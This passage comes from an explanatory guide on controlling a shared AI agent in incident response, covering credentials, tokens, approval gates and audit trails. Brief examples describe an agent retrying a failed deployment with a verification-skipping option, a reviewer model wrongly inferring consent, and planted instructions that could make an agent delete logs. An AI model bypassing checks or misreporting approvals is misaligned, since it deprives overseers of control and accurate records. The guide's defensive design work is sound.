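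When several keys fit the same destination, the proxy uses the one attached most narrowly, so a channel's key takes priority over the workspace's. If the service rejects that key, the proxy doesn't try the next one, which prevents a refused request from succeeding with a more powerful key. However, an expired key on the incident channel can therefore leave the agent without log access during an outage, even if the workspace has a key that works. Administrators can't set the order of keys attached at the same level, so Anthropic advises against attaching two there that fit the same destination.

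Claude Code has a similar barrier. Anthropic describes a proxy outside Claude Code's sandbox that restricts which domains a program can reach and prompts the user about new ones.

Keeping the key in a proxy protects it from theft but doesn't limit its use. If Dee asks for a rollback and the channel has a deployment key, the proxy attaches the key just as it would for Ben. The action's security depends on what the key allows, so creating a separate key that can only read logs does more to prevent a bad rollback than hiding a powerful key does.

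### Short-lived tokens and the missing requester

A stored key typically works until somebody replaces it. For systems that support it, Claude Tag can instead present a signed token that expires after ten minutes. According to the 10 September copy of Anthropic's *Identity token reference*, the token identifies the company, the agent and the system that should accept it. For requests from Slack, it can also include the workspace and the channel.

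If the receiving system is a gateway that the company runs in front of its own services, the gateway verifies the token directly. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and other authorization servers instead exchange the token for a credential of their own, which the proxy then uses. In both cases, the company doesn't need to store a permanent key with Anthropic.

Whoever runs the gateway has to check each token's signature, issuer, intended recipient, expiry time and subject, the field that names the agent. The subject is the easiest to forget because standard software doesn't check it automatically. Anthropic signs all its customers' tokens in the same way, so a valid signature proves only that Anthropic issued the token, and a gateway that didn't check the subject could accept another company's agent.

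The safest rule for a gateway is to accept only listed agents, but this is difficult for a team that creates a new Slack channel for every incident. Each agent belongs to one channel, so every new channel has a new agent that isn't on the list. The alternative is to accept every agent in the company, including agents in channels that don't exist yet. A permanent private channel for production changes avoids this choice because its agent keeps the same name across incidents.

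The token contains nothing about the person who made the request. A gateway can use it to determine that the request came from the agent in the checkout channel, but not whether Ben or Dee asked for it. A company therefore can't build the combined model at its gateway from this token alone.

An existing standard can identify both the agent and the person it acts for. OAuth is a widely used protocol for giving one program limited access to another without sharing a password. RFC 8693, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020, adds a way to exchange one token for another. The program sends an authorization server a subject token for the person it wants to act for, and can also include an actor token for itself. If the server approves the request, it issues a new token for the target system.

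If Chen asks the agent to correct a record, the token issued for that request could name Chen as the subject and the agent as the actor. The database could then check whether Chen may change the record and whether the agent may do so for Chen. RFC 8693 calls this delegation. It also permits impersonation, in which the token names only Chen. Delegation is the better choice for a shared agent because under impersonation the database can't distinguish the agent's request from one that Chen typed.

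The standard can also represent a chain of actors, such as an orchestrator agent that passes work to a subagent. The database should then base its decision on Chen and the current actor, and treat any earlier actors as information only.

RFC 8693 provides the format but leaves the policy to the company. An authorization server could give the agent all of Chen's rights, or it could produce the combined model by giving the agent only those that the channel also allows. The server also needs proof that the request came from Chen. A Slack message isn't an OAuth token, so Chen would have to sign in through the company's identity system at some point. During an overnight task, the requester wouldn't be there to sign in.

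Claude Tag's connection to authorization servers uses a different OAuth exchange, in which the server accepts the agent's token alone. The token's subject uses a newer identifier format from the IETF's WIMSE working group, which develops standards for identifying software that runs across several systems. Other systems can use this identifier to recognize the agent, but not to determine who made the request.

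### Temporary access during an incident

A shared agent usually doesn't need to change production, so a team can give it permanent read access and add write access for a short period when an incident requires it. Security engineers call this just-in-time access, or temporary elevation.

Suppose Chen finds that the migration has left thousands of orders with a missing field, and wants the agent to fill it in while Chen watches. A well-defined grant could have these terms:

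| Term | In the checkout incident |
|---|---|
| Who asks | Ana, as incident commander |
| Who grants it | Chen, as owner of the database |
| Who receives it | The agent in the private production channel |
| What it allows | Changes to one field in the orders table, for orders saved since 14:02 |
| When it ends | After 30 minutes, or when Ana closes the incident if that is sooner |

People should be able to grant an agent only the access they have themselves. Otherwise, they could use the agent to get around their own limits. If one person requests access and another grants it, two people have also considered the risk. In a small team at night, the same person may have to do both.

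A shared agent should have the narrowest permissions the system supports. An agent that needs to fill in a missing database field could also change customers' passwords if it had write access to the database, but not if it could only use a web service that fills in that field. Building such a service takes longer than an incident allows, so a team has to build one in advance for each repair it expects to need.

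Temporary access isn't always worth setting up. Ben can roll back the release himself, and giving the agent permission to do it may take longer than typing the command. Temporary access makes more sense for long or repetitive repairs, or when the only person with permission is about to leave.

Permanent write access is more dangerous than temporary access mainly because it exists when nobody is paying attention. If a team has 50 incidents a year and gives its agent write access for an hour in each, the agent has that access for 50 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 0.6% of the time. During the rest of the year, a planted instruction or a confused new colleague can't get it to change the database. Dern's quiet launch channel is an example of access that lasted longer than the work it was meant for.

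The comparison makes temporary access look slightly safer than it is, because the remaining 0.6% of the time falls during incidents, when people are tired and the agent is reading unfamiliar error messages. Temporary access gives the agent fewer chances to do harm, but a wrong repair during an incident would do as much damage as before.

In June, Anthropic announced temporary grants along with the combined check. The grants would let a user approve one sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access. The release notes up to 12 November don't mention them either.

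A team using Claude Tag can approximate them by hand. An administrator attaches a write-access bundle to the private channel and removes it after the incident. A new connector works even in a thread that is already running, if someone asks the agent to use the service by name. On the Enterprise plan, an Owner can also make someone a channel manager, who can add and delete credentials in that channel's bundle. Chen could have this role for the production channel, so nobody has to wake an administrator.

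With this method, somebody has to remember to remove the access, and people can forget after a long night working on an incident. Setting the time limit in the system that receives the request is safer. The team could create a database key that expires at 15:00, or program its gateway to refuse the agent's changes after that time.

Even then, access may not end on time. Anthropic's tokens can't be revoked, so one issued at 14:59 stays valid until 15:09 unless the gateway also checks its own deadline. If Amazon or Google has exchanged the token for one of its credentials, that credential works until it expires. Anthropic also notes that running sessions may keep a revoked credential briefly after someone deletes the bundle. If Chen needs the agent to stop changing records immediately, removing its access may be too slow, and the database itself has to refuse the next change.

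## Which actions need a human's approval, and how should review work?

Revoking an agent's access can be too slow to prevent a bad change, so some actions the agent is permitted to take should still wait for a person to review them. The rollback of release 42 is one, since Chen hasn't finished checking the migration. The team can put an approval gate in front of it, which holds the action until a named person decides whether it should go ahead. Each gate slows the response to an outage, and people who get many approval requests tend to stop reading them, so a team has to choose carefully which actions to gate.

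### Sorting actions by reach and reversibility

The harm an action can do depends mostly on how far its effect reaches and whether the team can restore the earlier state. A team can use these two properties to give each kind of action one of four rules. "Free" means that the agent acts without asking, and "notify" means that it acts and immediately posts what it did in the incident channel. The other two rules require approval from one person or from two. For the checkout service, the rules might look like this:

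| Action | Who or what it affects | Can the team reverse it? | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read telemetry without customer details | Nobody outside the team | Nothing to reverse | Free | A gate would slow the diagnosis and prevent almost no harm |
| Post a status update inside the company | Colleagues | Yes, with a correction | Notify | Responders can spot a mistake and correct it |
| Publish a status update to customers | All customers | Only partly, since people act on what they read | One approver | A wrong promise brings more calls and more failed payments |
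| Restart one instance of the service | The requests it is handling | Yes, but the restart erases evidence in memory | Notify | Other instances take over within seconds |
| Roll back a release that changed only code | Every customer at the checkout | Usually, by deploying the newer release again | One approver | The effect is wide but short |
| Roll back a release that also changed the database | Every customer, and stored orders | Perhaps not | Two people | The service and the data usually have different experts |
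| Change customers' data | Every record that matches the command | Only with a backup or a copy of the old values | Two people | One wrong condition can alter thousands of records |

Software practitioners seem to make similar distinctions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. Participants were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access, but more reluctant about sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task they had set.

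Classifying a command requires knowing its scope as well as its name. Restarting one of twelve instances interrupts a few requests, while restarting all twelve at once causes an outage. The notify rule therefore needs limits, such as allowing one restart per hour and requiring the agent to save the logs first. If the first restart doesn't help, the agent should ask a person.

An agent's messages need careful review even when they are technically simple. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets Claude Code work on all his own code without approval prompts. He switches to manual review when it comments on a pull request for him, because that work affects other teams.

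A team can also prepare for an action so that it falls under a lighter approval rule. If the shop had tested release 41 against the new database structure before deploying release 42, rolling back would need only one approver. This matters most at 3 a.m., when finding a second approver may take longer than the rollback.

### What makes an approval valid

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds a common sequence in the major agent platforms, in which an agent must pause before a consequential action, present structured information to a person, and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. Whether this prevents a mistake depends on what the information contains and who makes the decision.

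An approval should cover one exact action, on one target, with the parameters shown. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with an option that skips verification. A general approval to "deploy release 41" might seem to cover the second command too, although it removes a protection the first one had.

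The approver also needs to see the evidence and the expected effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script.

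The description of the effect should come from the deployment tool where possible, since the agent's own summary may repeat the agent's mistake. An attacker could also exploit that summary. The Singapore document cites work by Google DeepMind on possible attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

The approver must be allowed to take the action themselves. Otherwise Dee could approve a rollback that she isn't allowed to run. The approval should also expire after a short time, or sooner if the release, the database or the command changes. Some deployment systems already do part of this. AWS's *PutApprovalResult*, which documents approvals in Amazon's release pipeline, describes a token for each open request that the system uses to check whether the request is still valid.

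By 14:26, the agent has posted its diagnosis and Chen is still testing the migration. A good approval request for the rollback would look like this:

| Part of the request | Content at 14:26 |
|---|---|
| Action | Deploy release 41 of the checkout service in place of release 42 |
| Target | All 12 production instances of checkout, and no other service |
| Parameters | One instance first, then a two-minute pause, then the rest; all deployment checks on; no change to the database |
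| Evidence | The error rate was 0.3% before the release at 14:02 and 6% by 14:10. No other change appears in the deployment history. Nobody has established whether the code or the migration is at fault |
| Expected effect | If the code is at fault, errors fall below 0.5% within five minutes of the last deployment |
| **Migration warning** | **The database keeps its new structure after the rollback. Release 41 may be unable to read about 3,100 orders saved since 14:02, or may save new orders incorrectly. Chen's test is not finished** |
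| If it goes wrong | Stop after the first instance and deploy release 42 there again. This does not repair any order that release 41 has already saved incorrectly |
| Approvers | Ben for the deployment and Chen for the database; both must approve |
| Expiry | 14:41, or sooner if anyone deploys another release, changes the database structure or edits this request |

Ana isn't on the list of approvers because she can't deploy or write to the database. As incident commander, she still decides whether and when to restore service this way, and gives Ben the go-ahead. Ben asked for the rollback, but his approval is still useful because it confirms that the agent turned his request into the right command, while Chen's approval provides an independent check. The deployment tool should require both approvals before starting, and it should compare the current release and database structure with those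 in the request just before it acts.

If Chen presses "reject", the agent also has to be told how much that rules out. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. Chen may mean that this rollback has to wait for the test, or that any return to release 41 is unsafe. An agent that treats every rejection as applying to a single action could propose the same rollback two minutes later with a slightly different command.

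A thumbs-up in chat meets very few of these conditions. If the agent asks "Shall I roll back?" and somebody adds the emoji, nobody has named a release or a set of instances. The emoji has no expiry time, and in most channels anyone can add it. It may also just mean "I've seen this". A team could build a valid gate with a chat button, but the button would have to open the full request and check who pressed it.

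Pull-request review comes much closer, because the reviewer sees the exact lines that will change. Amazon's code-hosting service also records which revision of a pull request was current when its approval state changed, according to AWS's *ApprovalStateChangedEventMetadata*, so an earlier approval need not carry over to later edits. But a pull request shows changes to code, and the danger in the checkout incident lies in the stored orders. A rollback may not change any code, since the deployment tool can install an older version. When the code does change, a change approved at 14:30 can be deployed hours later, when the situation is different.

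### How AWS, Microsoft and PagerDuty handle approval

AWS DevOps Agent could only investigate and advise until an update dated 25 August 2026 let it make changes. Takayama (2026) tested the new feature three days later in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, which quotes Amazon's user guide at length. An administrator first gives the agent a role that sets the upper limit on its permissions. A person must then approve each change, after which the agent receives temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation and resources, however broad the role is.

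Even with the operator's approval, the agent won't delete resources such as databases or servers, or change its own permission boundaries. It is also limited to a list of supported operations. In Takayama's first test, it couldn't restore a missing firewall rule because that operation wasn't on the list. In the second, it asked to add a missing network route, Takayama approved, and the demonstration application recovered.

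The person approving can choose how much to allow. The example button labels in AWS's *ApprovalAction* are "Approve Exact", "Approve Broader" and "Reject". According to AWS, an approval for an action on its cloud specifies the operation and the resource, and can fix other parameters. It can be used once or repeatedly for up to four hours, and can cover several resources that match a pattern. The broader option would be a poor choice for the checkout rollback, because an approval that Ben gave at 14:30 could still be valid at 18:00, after he has gone home and Chen has changed the database. During an outage, people will be tempted to choose it anyway to avoid being asked again.

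AWS also accepts a written reason for a rejection but ignores one for an approval. If Chen approved the rollback because a test on a copy of the database had passed, the team would have to record that reason elsewhere.

In Azure SRE Agent, read commands run immediately, while write commands wait for approval if the agent is in review mode. According to Microsoft, the agent refuses commands that delete or remove resources, as well as every command for the service that stores passwords and keys. This is a sensible minimum, although other commands can still destroy data by overwriting it. Microsoft's sample request for a restart names the action and the service and lists three pieces of evidence. Another sample warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. Neither sample includes an expiry time or steps to take if the restart fails.

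Microsoft's documentation also describes two limits that an incident team could easily miss. The approve and deny buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure, so in review mode the agent can send an email or post to a Teams channel without waiting for approval, although the incident team can add its own checks for those actions. Also, only administrators of the agent can approve operations, and they may not be responsible for the service. Ben might therefore be unable to approve his own rollback, while an administrator who knows nothing about the migration could.

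PagerDuty uses a simpler switch. Its software for connecting outside AI assistants can change things only if someone starts it with the option "--enable-write-tools". The switch doesn't check individual changes, so reviewing them depends on the assistant's own confirmation prompt and on whoever reads it. PagerDuty's *Incident Response Automation* advises teams to expose only the tools they need and to review each action before confirming it, especially with a tool that can update many incidents at once.

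None of these pages describes a two-person rule for an agent's action. Amazon has a separate service for approval teams, in which a set number of members must agree. According to AWS's *UpdateApprovalTeam*, changes to an active team also need the team's approval, so one member can't lower the required number or add someone alone. A company could use something similar in its deployment tool, with Ben and Chen as the required members.

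### Do people read what they approve?

Most of the evidence comes from developers who use coding agents at their desks. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and later gave a figure of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. In an experiment described in the same article, a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it.

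The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that judges each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding the testers would have raised that rate only to 89.6%, because they caught just six commands that the model missed.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a bad command couldn't damage their own systems. Ben, whose customers can't pay, would probably give a command more attention than the testers did, but would also have less time to read it.

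*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers about their ordinary habits, supports the same conclusion. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than others, which suggests that warning people won't fix the problem. Another possible explanation is that heavy users approve more actions and hear about more incidents. The sample wasn't representative, and people may underreport a habit they're embarrassed about.

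Some users let the agent act without asking for approval. They had done so in 80 of the 290 reports in the file study, sometimes because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in a larger share. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Watching and interrupting can work well for an investigation, but it can't stop a database change that finishes before anyone can interrupt it.

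Review this poor can take more time than it saves. In the earlier example of an agent that was right 80% of the time, a reviewer who caught every wrong repair would be worth a delay of up to 7.5 minutes. One who caught 13.6% of them would be worth only 7.5 × 0.136, or about one minute. So if Ben approves restarts as inattentively as the testers approved commands, and takes more than a minute, the team would do better on average without requiring his approval. The calculation doesn't apply to the migration, where a single mistake could permanently destroy orders.

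The usual reply is that reviewers would pay more attention to fewer, better-chosen approval requests. According to the Singapore document, Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Some data from Anthropic supports this, as users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it shows what the agent is trying to do. But people often reject a plan because they'd prefer a different one, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

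Even early in a session, the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so showing fewer prompts can't fully solve the problem. Tiredness explains why the share they caught fell from 17% to 5%, but not why it started so low. The content of the request probably matters as much as the number of requests. The request for release 42 therefore shows the migration warning in bold, and Chen has to approve that part specifically.

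Rules written in advance can also let agents overreach. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved actions one at a time, some relied on an automatic reviewer, and some wrote policies about which consequences to allow. The policies stopped less overreach than either other method, but people had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. A team that replaces many approval prompts with a few rules should therefore test the rules on past incidents before relying on them.

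An automatic reviewer could take over the routine checks, but it might wrongly approve an action like the checkout rollback. The first version of Anthropic's reviewer was given the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the results of the agent's queries. Its input would have included the migration if Chen's warning was among those messages, but not if the migration was recorded only in the deployment history. The reviewer also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

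A team also needs a way to tell when approval has become a formality. Microsoft suggests running its agent in review mode for two to four weeks, then letting it act alone on the patterns that people consistently approve. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a preference. If Ben has approved 30 restarts without reading the requests, his approvals are little evidence that the restarts were right. The team would do better to count how many of the restarts restored service without side effects. Nobody can read the request for release 42 in three seconds, so the team could also look at how quickly people approve.

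Hardly any direct evidence about human review comes from incidents. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes a study in which eight on-call engineers reviewed an agent's changes to runbooks, a task they could leave until the incident was over. None of these studies measured how well a tired engineer reviews a proposed repair while a service is down.

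### Keeping responders able to judge a repair

Chen can spot the danger in the rollback because of long experience with the database. When an agent does most of the investigating, people get less of the practice that builds such experience. The human-factors researcher Lisanne Bainbridge likewise argued in a 1983 paper that industrial automation takes over routine work and leaves people responsible for new and abnormal situations, with less practice at handling them. She concluded that operators of automated systems need more skill and training than before.

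Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, applies that argument to incident response. He predicts that the average repair time will fall for most incidents but rise sharply for complex ones, because responders will have become less familiar with their systems. He has no data to support this forecast, and he works at Rootly, which has helped develop an incident simulator. But the mechanism is plausible, and engineers could lose practice quickly. If eight engineers share 50 incidents a year and an agent resolves 40 of them, each engineer handles little more than one a year.

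Reviewing the agent's work may not make up for this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the act of overseeing an agent wears down the abilities needed to oversee it. Kalache also doubts that engineers learn enough by asking an agent to explain its steps, and compares this to learning tennis by watching Serena Williams.

He models his remedy on aviation. Under US rules, airline captains must complete training or a proficiency check every six months, covering emergencies that most of them will never face in flight. He also recalls TransAsia Airways Flight 235, whose crew misidentified an engine problem shortly after takeoff. The aircraft could have continued on its other engine, but it crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. Pilots of such aircraft presumably train for engine failure, so the accident also suggests that drills reduce the risk of a wrong diagnosis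 but don't eliminate it.

Software teams can practise more cheaply. The simulator from Rootly and Uptime Labs puts an engineer in the incident commander's role during an outage at a fictional online shop, with language models playing the chief executive and customer support. A team can also switch the agent off for a drill on its own test system, or have the on-call engineer write down a diagnosis before reading the agent's. If the team withholds the agent's report in some minor incidents to measure how much the agent helps, those incidents also give engineers practice.

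The team could test whether people catch the agent's mistakes, which a drill with the agent switched off doesn't show. It could have the agent propose a convincing but wrong repair on the test system, such as a rollback across a migration, and see who stops it. The result would also give the team its own catch rate to use in place of the 13.6%.

Vendors such as Cognition and Resolve AI, whose agents respond to alerts before engineers do, want engineers to spend their effort reviewing the result. In a post about its own products, AWS describes a pipeline that diagnoses the cause of an alarm, writes a code change and opens a pull request. Someone must approve the change before the pipeline deploys it, and AWS calls this approval "the only human touchpoint".

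With this arrangement, the engineer sleeps through the night and reviews one complete change in the morning, after the tests have run, instead of answering dozens of prompts. For a recurring bug with a small fix in the code, this is probably better than waking Ben to approve each step.

Review is difficult because the reviewer hasn't followed the investigation. Wu and colleagues cite interviews in which developers found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as proof that it was correct. AWS, while promoting an automated review feature, observes that teams under pressure approve changes without examining them thoroughly. Because approving the pull request also triggers the deployment, the reviewer has to judge its effect on live data as well as the code. In the checkout incident, 6% of requests were failing, so somebody would have to be awake to decide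 on a mitigation, even if the review of a permanent fix could wait until morning.

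## What record lets an agent's action be traced to a person?

An engineer who reviews an agent's work in the morning also has to find out how each change happened. Suppose the checkout team's deployment tool had no approval gate. Ana put the rollback on hold at 14:17, but the tool's log shows that at 14:20 an account called "claude-incident" replaced release 42 with release 41 on all 12 instances. Ana, Ben and Chen each assume one of the others told the agent to go ahead.

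To trace an agent's action to a person, a team needs an audit trail that shows what happened, which account the agent used, who requested the action and who approved it.

### Four questions about one action

The team has to find out which account acted, who asked for the rollback, who approved it, and what the agent had read before it acted. Each question needs its own answer. The person who asked for the rollback may not have had the authority to approve it, and the agent may have acted on a sincere request because it hadn't seen the warning about the migration.

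The deployment log entry shows only which account acted. The tool would have received the same key no matter who typed the request, and Claude Tag's signed tokens don't identify the requester either.

The account named in a log may not show which agent acted if agents in several channels share it. According to Anthropic's *Connect a Google Cloud identity* (copy of 10 September), an agent can work in Google Cloud through a service account or directly under its own identity. The storage log shows the service account as the caller in the first case and the agent's full identifier in the second. That identifier belongs to a single Slack channel, so a reviewer at least knows which channel to search. Google keeps these data-access logs off by default, so a team has to turn them on before it needs them.

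A personal agent's actions are easy to trace to a person, but it is harder to tell whether the person or the agent acted. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* states that each session record contains a verified user ID and email address. But Malhotra's release agent runs with his permissions, so the system it changes may log the agent's commands exactly as it logs those he types himself.

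### The fields of a sufficient record

A sufficient record answers all four questions and contains enough detail for someone to reconstruct the decision. For the 14:20 rollback, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action identifier | act-4271, which also appears in the deployment log |
| Time | Started at 14:20:07, finished at 14:21:30 |
| Requester | Dee, in a Slack message at 14:19 |
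| Approver | None; the tool didn't require one |
| Session | A thread that Ben opened at 14:12 to ask for the deployment history |
| Model and instructions | The exact model version, and version 18 of the channel instructions |
| What the agent had read | This thread and the deployment history, but not the thread with Chen's warning and Ana's hold |
| Tool call and parameters | Deploy release 41 of checkout to all 12 production instances at once |
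| Credential | The incident channel's deployment key, under the account "claude-incident" |
| Result | The tool reported release 41 running on all 12 instances |

The record lists the requester and the session separately because several people can direct one session. Ben opened the thread, but Dee's reply moved the agent from answering questions to changing production. The record should therefore point to her message as well as the thread.

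If a tool doesn't require approval, writing "None; the tool didn't require one" in the approver field is more useful than leaving it empty, because an empty field could also mean that somebody approved the action and the software failed to record it. If the tool does require approval, the record needs the approver's name, the time and the exact request that person saw.

The model and its instructions can change between the incident and the review. If the record omits their versions, a team that tries to repeat the agent's decision may be testing a different agent. The list of what the agent had read can show that the model never received Ana's hold, but finding the hold on the list wouldn't prove that the model took it into account.

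The parameters show that the agent deployed to all 12 instances at once, without trying one first. The result should come from the deployment tool. A successful deployment shows that the old release is running, but not that it can read the orders saved since 14:02.

Finding all this quickly depends on the action identifier. A gateway in front of the deployment tool could create one when the agent's request arrives, return it to the agent's platform and pass it on to the tool. Existing identifiers are a poor substitute because one Slack thread or one token can lead to many actions. Claude Tag reuses a token for about five minutes when it calls the same gateway, so Anthropic warns that the same token ID will appear on many requests. It also advises that gateways log the token's subject and their own decision, but never the token itself.

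### Tracing the rollback backwards

With this record in place, the team can work back from the change to the person in a few minutes:

1. The deployment log shows the change at 14:20, the account "claude-incident" and the identifier act-4271.
2. The gateway's log has the same identifier, together with the full command and the channel's agent. It also shows that the tool required no approval, so nobody bypassed a gate.
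3. The agent platform's record links act-4271 to a session. In the transcript, the last message before the command is a request to roll back at once because customers can't pay.
4. That message has a Slack user ID, which the company's staff directory matches to Dee.
5. Earlier in the transcript, the reviewers find the deployment history but neither Chen's warning nor Ana's hold, both of which were in Ben's other thread.

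A reviewer who checked only who opened the session would have blamed Ben. The team should then trace forwards from Dee's message, because one request can lead to several actions. The agent might also have restarted an instance or told another channel that payments were working again.

Without a shared identifier, the reviewers would have to match records by account, time and parameters. That would probably work here, since few sessions deploy anything in a given minute. It is less reliable when an agent makes hundreds of similar database changes in an hour, or when the systems' clocks differ by more than the time between two actions.

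### What Claude Tag records

At its launch, Claude Tag seemed to offer a record that could trace an agent's action to a person. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), the announcement of 23 June, said administrators could view a log of everything the agent had done and who had requested each task. Anthropic's *What is Claude Tag?*, a help article from the launch, described an audit page with every scheduled and one-time task. News coverage repeated the claim; The Executive Brief's *Anthropic drops Claude Tag into Slack* said administrators could review "a complete log of every action".

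Anthropic's documentation of 3 December contradicts this: "There is no per-action log of every task and who asked." The Activity page, which only an Owner can open, has tabs for scheduled work, memory and network events. It is more likely that the announcement overstated what the product had than that Anthropic removed a log after the launch. When Pluto Security tested the product in July, a few weeks after the launch, the audit page already had the same three tabs.

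Pluto Security published one of the network events from its test. The entry records a request that the proxy blocked, with the destination, the time, the agent, the session, the Slack thread and the Slack user who triggered it. With a similar entry for a deployment request, an investigator could find the thread it came from. However, the field for Slack users is a list of "participants", so an entry from a busy thread might name more than one person.

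In July, the export left out traffic from Git, the system that stores versions of code, and from connectors that use the MCP protocol. Pluto Security had the agent create an issue on GitHub and found no trace of it in the export for that hour or the hours around it. In its December documentation, Anthropic calls the whole export "best effort" and warns that a request can go through without an entry. An entry is evidence that the agent sent a request, but a missing entry doesn't show that it sent none. To find out whether the agent deployed release 41, the team also has to check the deployment tool's log.

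Session transcripts are the fullest record, but a company can read them only if it is on the Enterprise plan and has turned on the Compliance API, an interface through which other software retrieves records. According to the 13 November copy of Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, a transcript includes people's messages, the agent's answers, and its tool calls with their results. It has separate fields for who started the session and who sent each message, since these may be different people. Either field can be empty when Anthropic has no person on record.

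The interface also has some traps for a hurried investigator:

- A search by user ID returns only sessions that the user owns. The channel's agent owns the session in the checkout thread, so a search for Dee's sessions would miss it.
- When someone retrieves the transcript itself, the field for who started the session is always empty. That name is available only from the list of sessions.
- By default, the interface cuts off each tool input after 10,000 bytes. A long database script would be incomplete unless the investigator asked for the larger limit of about 1 MiB.
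- Consecutive messages can have the same timestamp or appear slightly out of order. Sorting them by time could put Dee's request after the action it caused.

Transcripts leave out images and the model's intermediate reasoning. If Ben pasted a screenshot of an error graph, the reviewers would have to look for it in Slack. Anthropic's *Remote*, the technical reference for these records, says that Anthropic also withholds some notes that its apps attach to a user's message without showing the user. A transcript therefore doesn't show everything the agent had read. The message fields that Anthropic describes for Claude Code include the model version, but those for Claude Tag don't.

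Several incomplete records can still lead to the right person if the team uses them together:

| Record | What it contributes | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Slack thread | The request, later replies and anything the agent reported | Deleted messages, and commands the agent didn't mention |
| Pull request | The code change and a link to the Slack thread | Which reply in the thread prompted the change |
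| Connected service's log | The change and the agent's service account | The requester |
| Network export | The destination, time, session and Slack users | Any request, since the export is best effort |
| Session transcript | Messages, tool calls and results, with senders where known | Images, the model's reasoning and some added notes |
| Activity page | Scheduled tasks and who created them | One-time tasks |

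To trace the 14:20 rollback, a company on the cheaper Team plan would start with the deployment log, then search the incident channel around that time and find Dee's message. If she had since deleted it, only the network export might still connect her to the rollback. Anthropic describes no approver field in any of these records, so a reviewer has to find an approval given in chat among the other replies and interpret it.

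The agent can open a pull request when someone asks it to in the channel or in a private message. According to Anthropic's documentation of 1 December, GitHub shows the same author either way, so the author alone isn't enough to tell where the request came from. Anthropic also notes that when a task uses someone's personal connectors, only that person can open the detailed session. A colleague writing the postmortem would have to ask them for it.

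Scheduled tasks can mislead reviewers in another way. In July, Pluto Security couldn't see who had created a routine, and Anthropic has since added a "Created by" entry. But if Dee later changed what Ben's hourly check does, "Created by" might still show Ben's name.

### When the log shows the requester's name

Rootly (2026) announced in June that its agent acts with the requester's permissions and that the audit trail attributes each change to that person. If Dee asked the agent to lower the severity of the checkout incident, the log would contain her name, so nobody would need to compare it with Slack threads to find out who made the request.

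This makes the requester easy to find but can hide how much the agent decided. In one of Rootly's examples, a responder who doesn't know which severity applies tells the agent to set it. The agent compares the situation with the team's definitions, chooses a level and makes the change, which Rootly attributes to the responder. Rootly doesn't explain in its announcement whether the entry also shows that an agent was involved. If it doesn't, a reader can't tell whether Ana chose the severity herself or left it to the agent.

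The best log entry would name both the person and the agent, as the delegation format in RFC 8693 allows. A reviewer could then trace the action to the person without assuming that they chose the exact command.

### Why the agent's own summary isn't enough

After the rollback, the agent might post, "I rolled back release 42 after the team approved it." That message can help reviewers find the relevant records, but it isn't independent evidence, because the model that acted also wrote it. If the model misread the situation, its message may repeat the mistake. It might also infer consent where there was none, as Anthropic's automatic reviewer did, and report an approval that nobody gave.

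The deployment log is better evidence because another system wrote it without interpreting the conversation. A transcript falls in between. The platform records tool calls as they occur, so reviewers can check the exact command without trusting the agent's description of it. But for sessions that run on people's own computers, Anthropic marks some assistant messages as unverified because the user's program sent them as conversation history and Anthropic couldn't match them to any response it had captured.

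The agent must also be unable to change the records. An incident agent needs to read logs, and an administrator in a hurry might give it a key that can also delete them. A planted instruction, or a badly worded request to free up disk space, could then lead the agent to erase the evidence of an earlier action. The agent's key should therefore be read-only, and the software that writes the audit trail should use a different key. A file like Malhotra's lessons.md isn't an audit trail, because the agent writes the entries itself.

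Copying each record to a separate server as soon as possible also helps, because the copy survives if the agent damages the machine it was working on. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) recommends constantly transferring logs from their sources to a small number of log servers.

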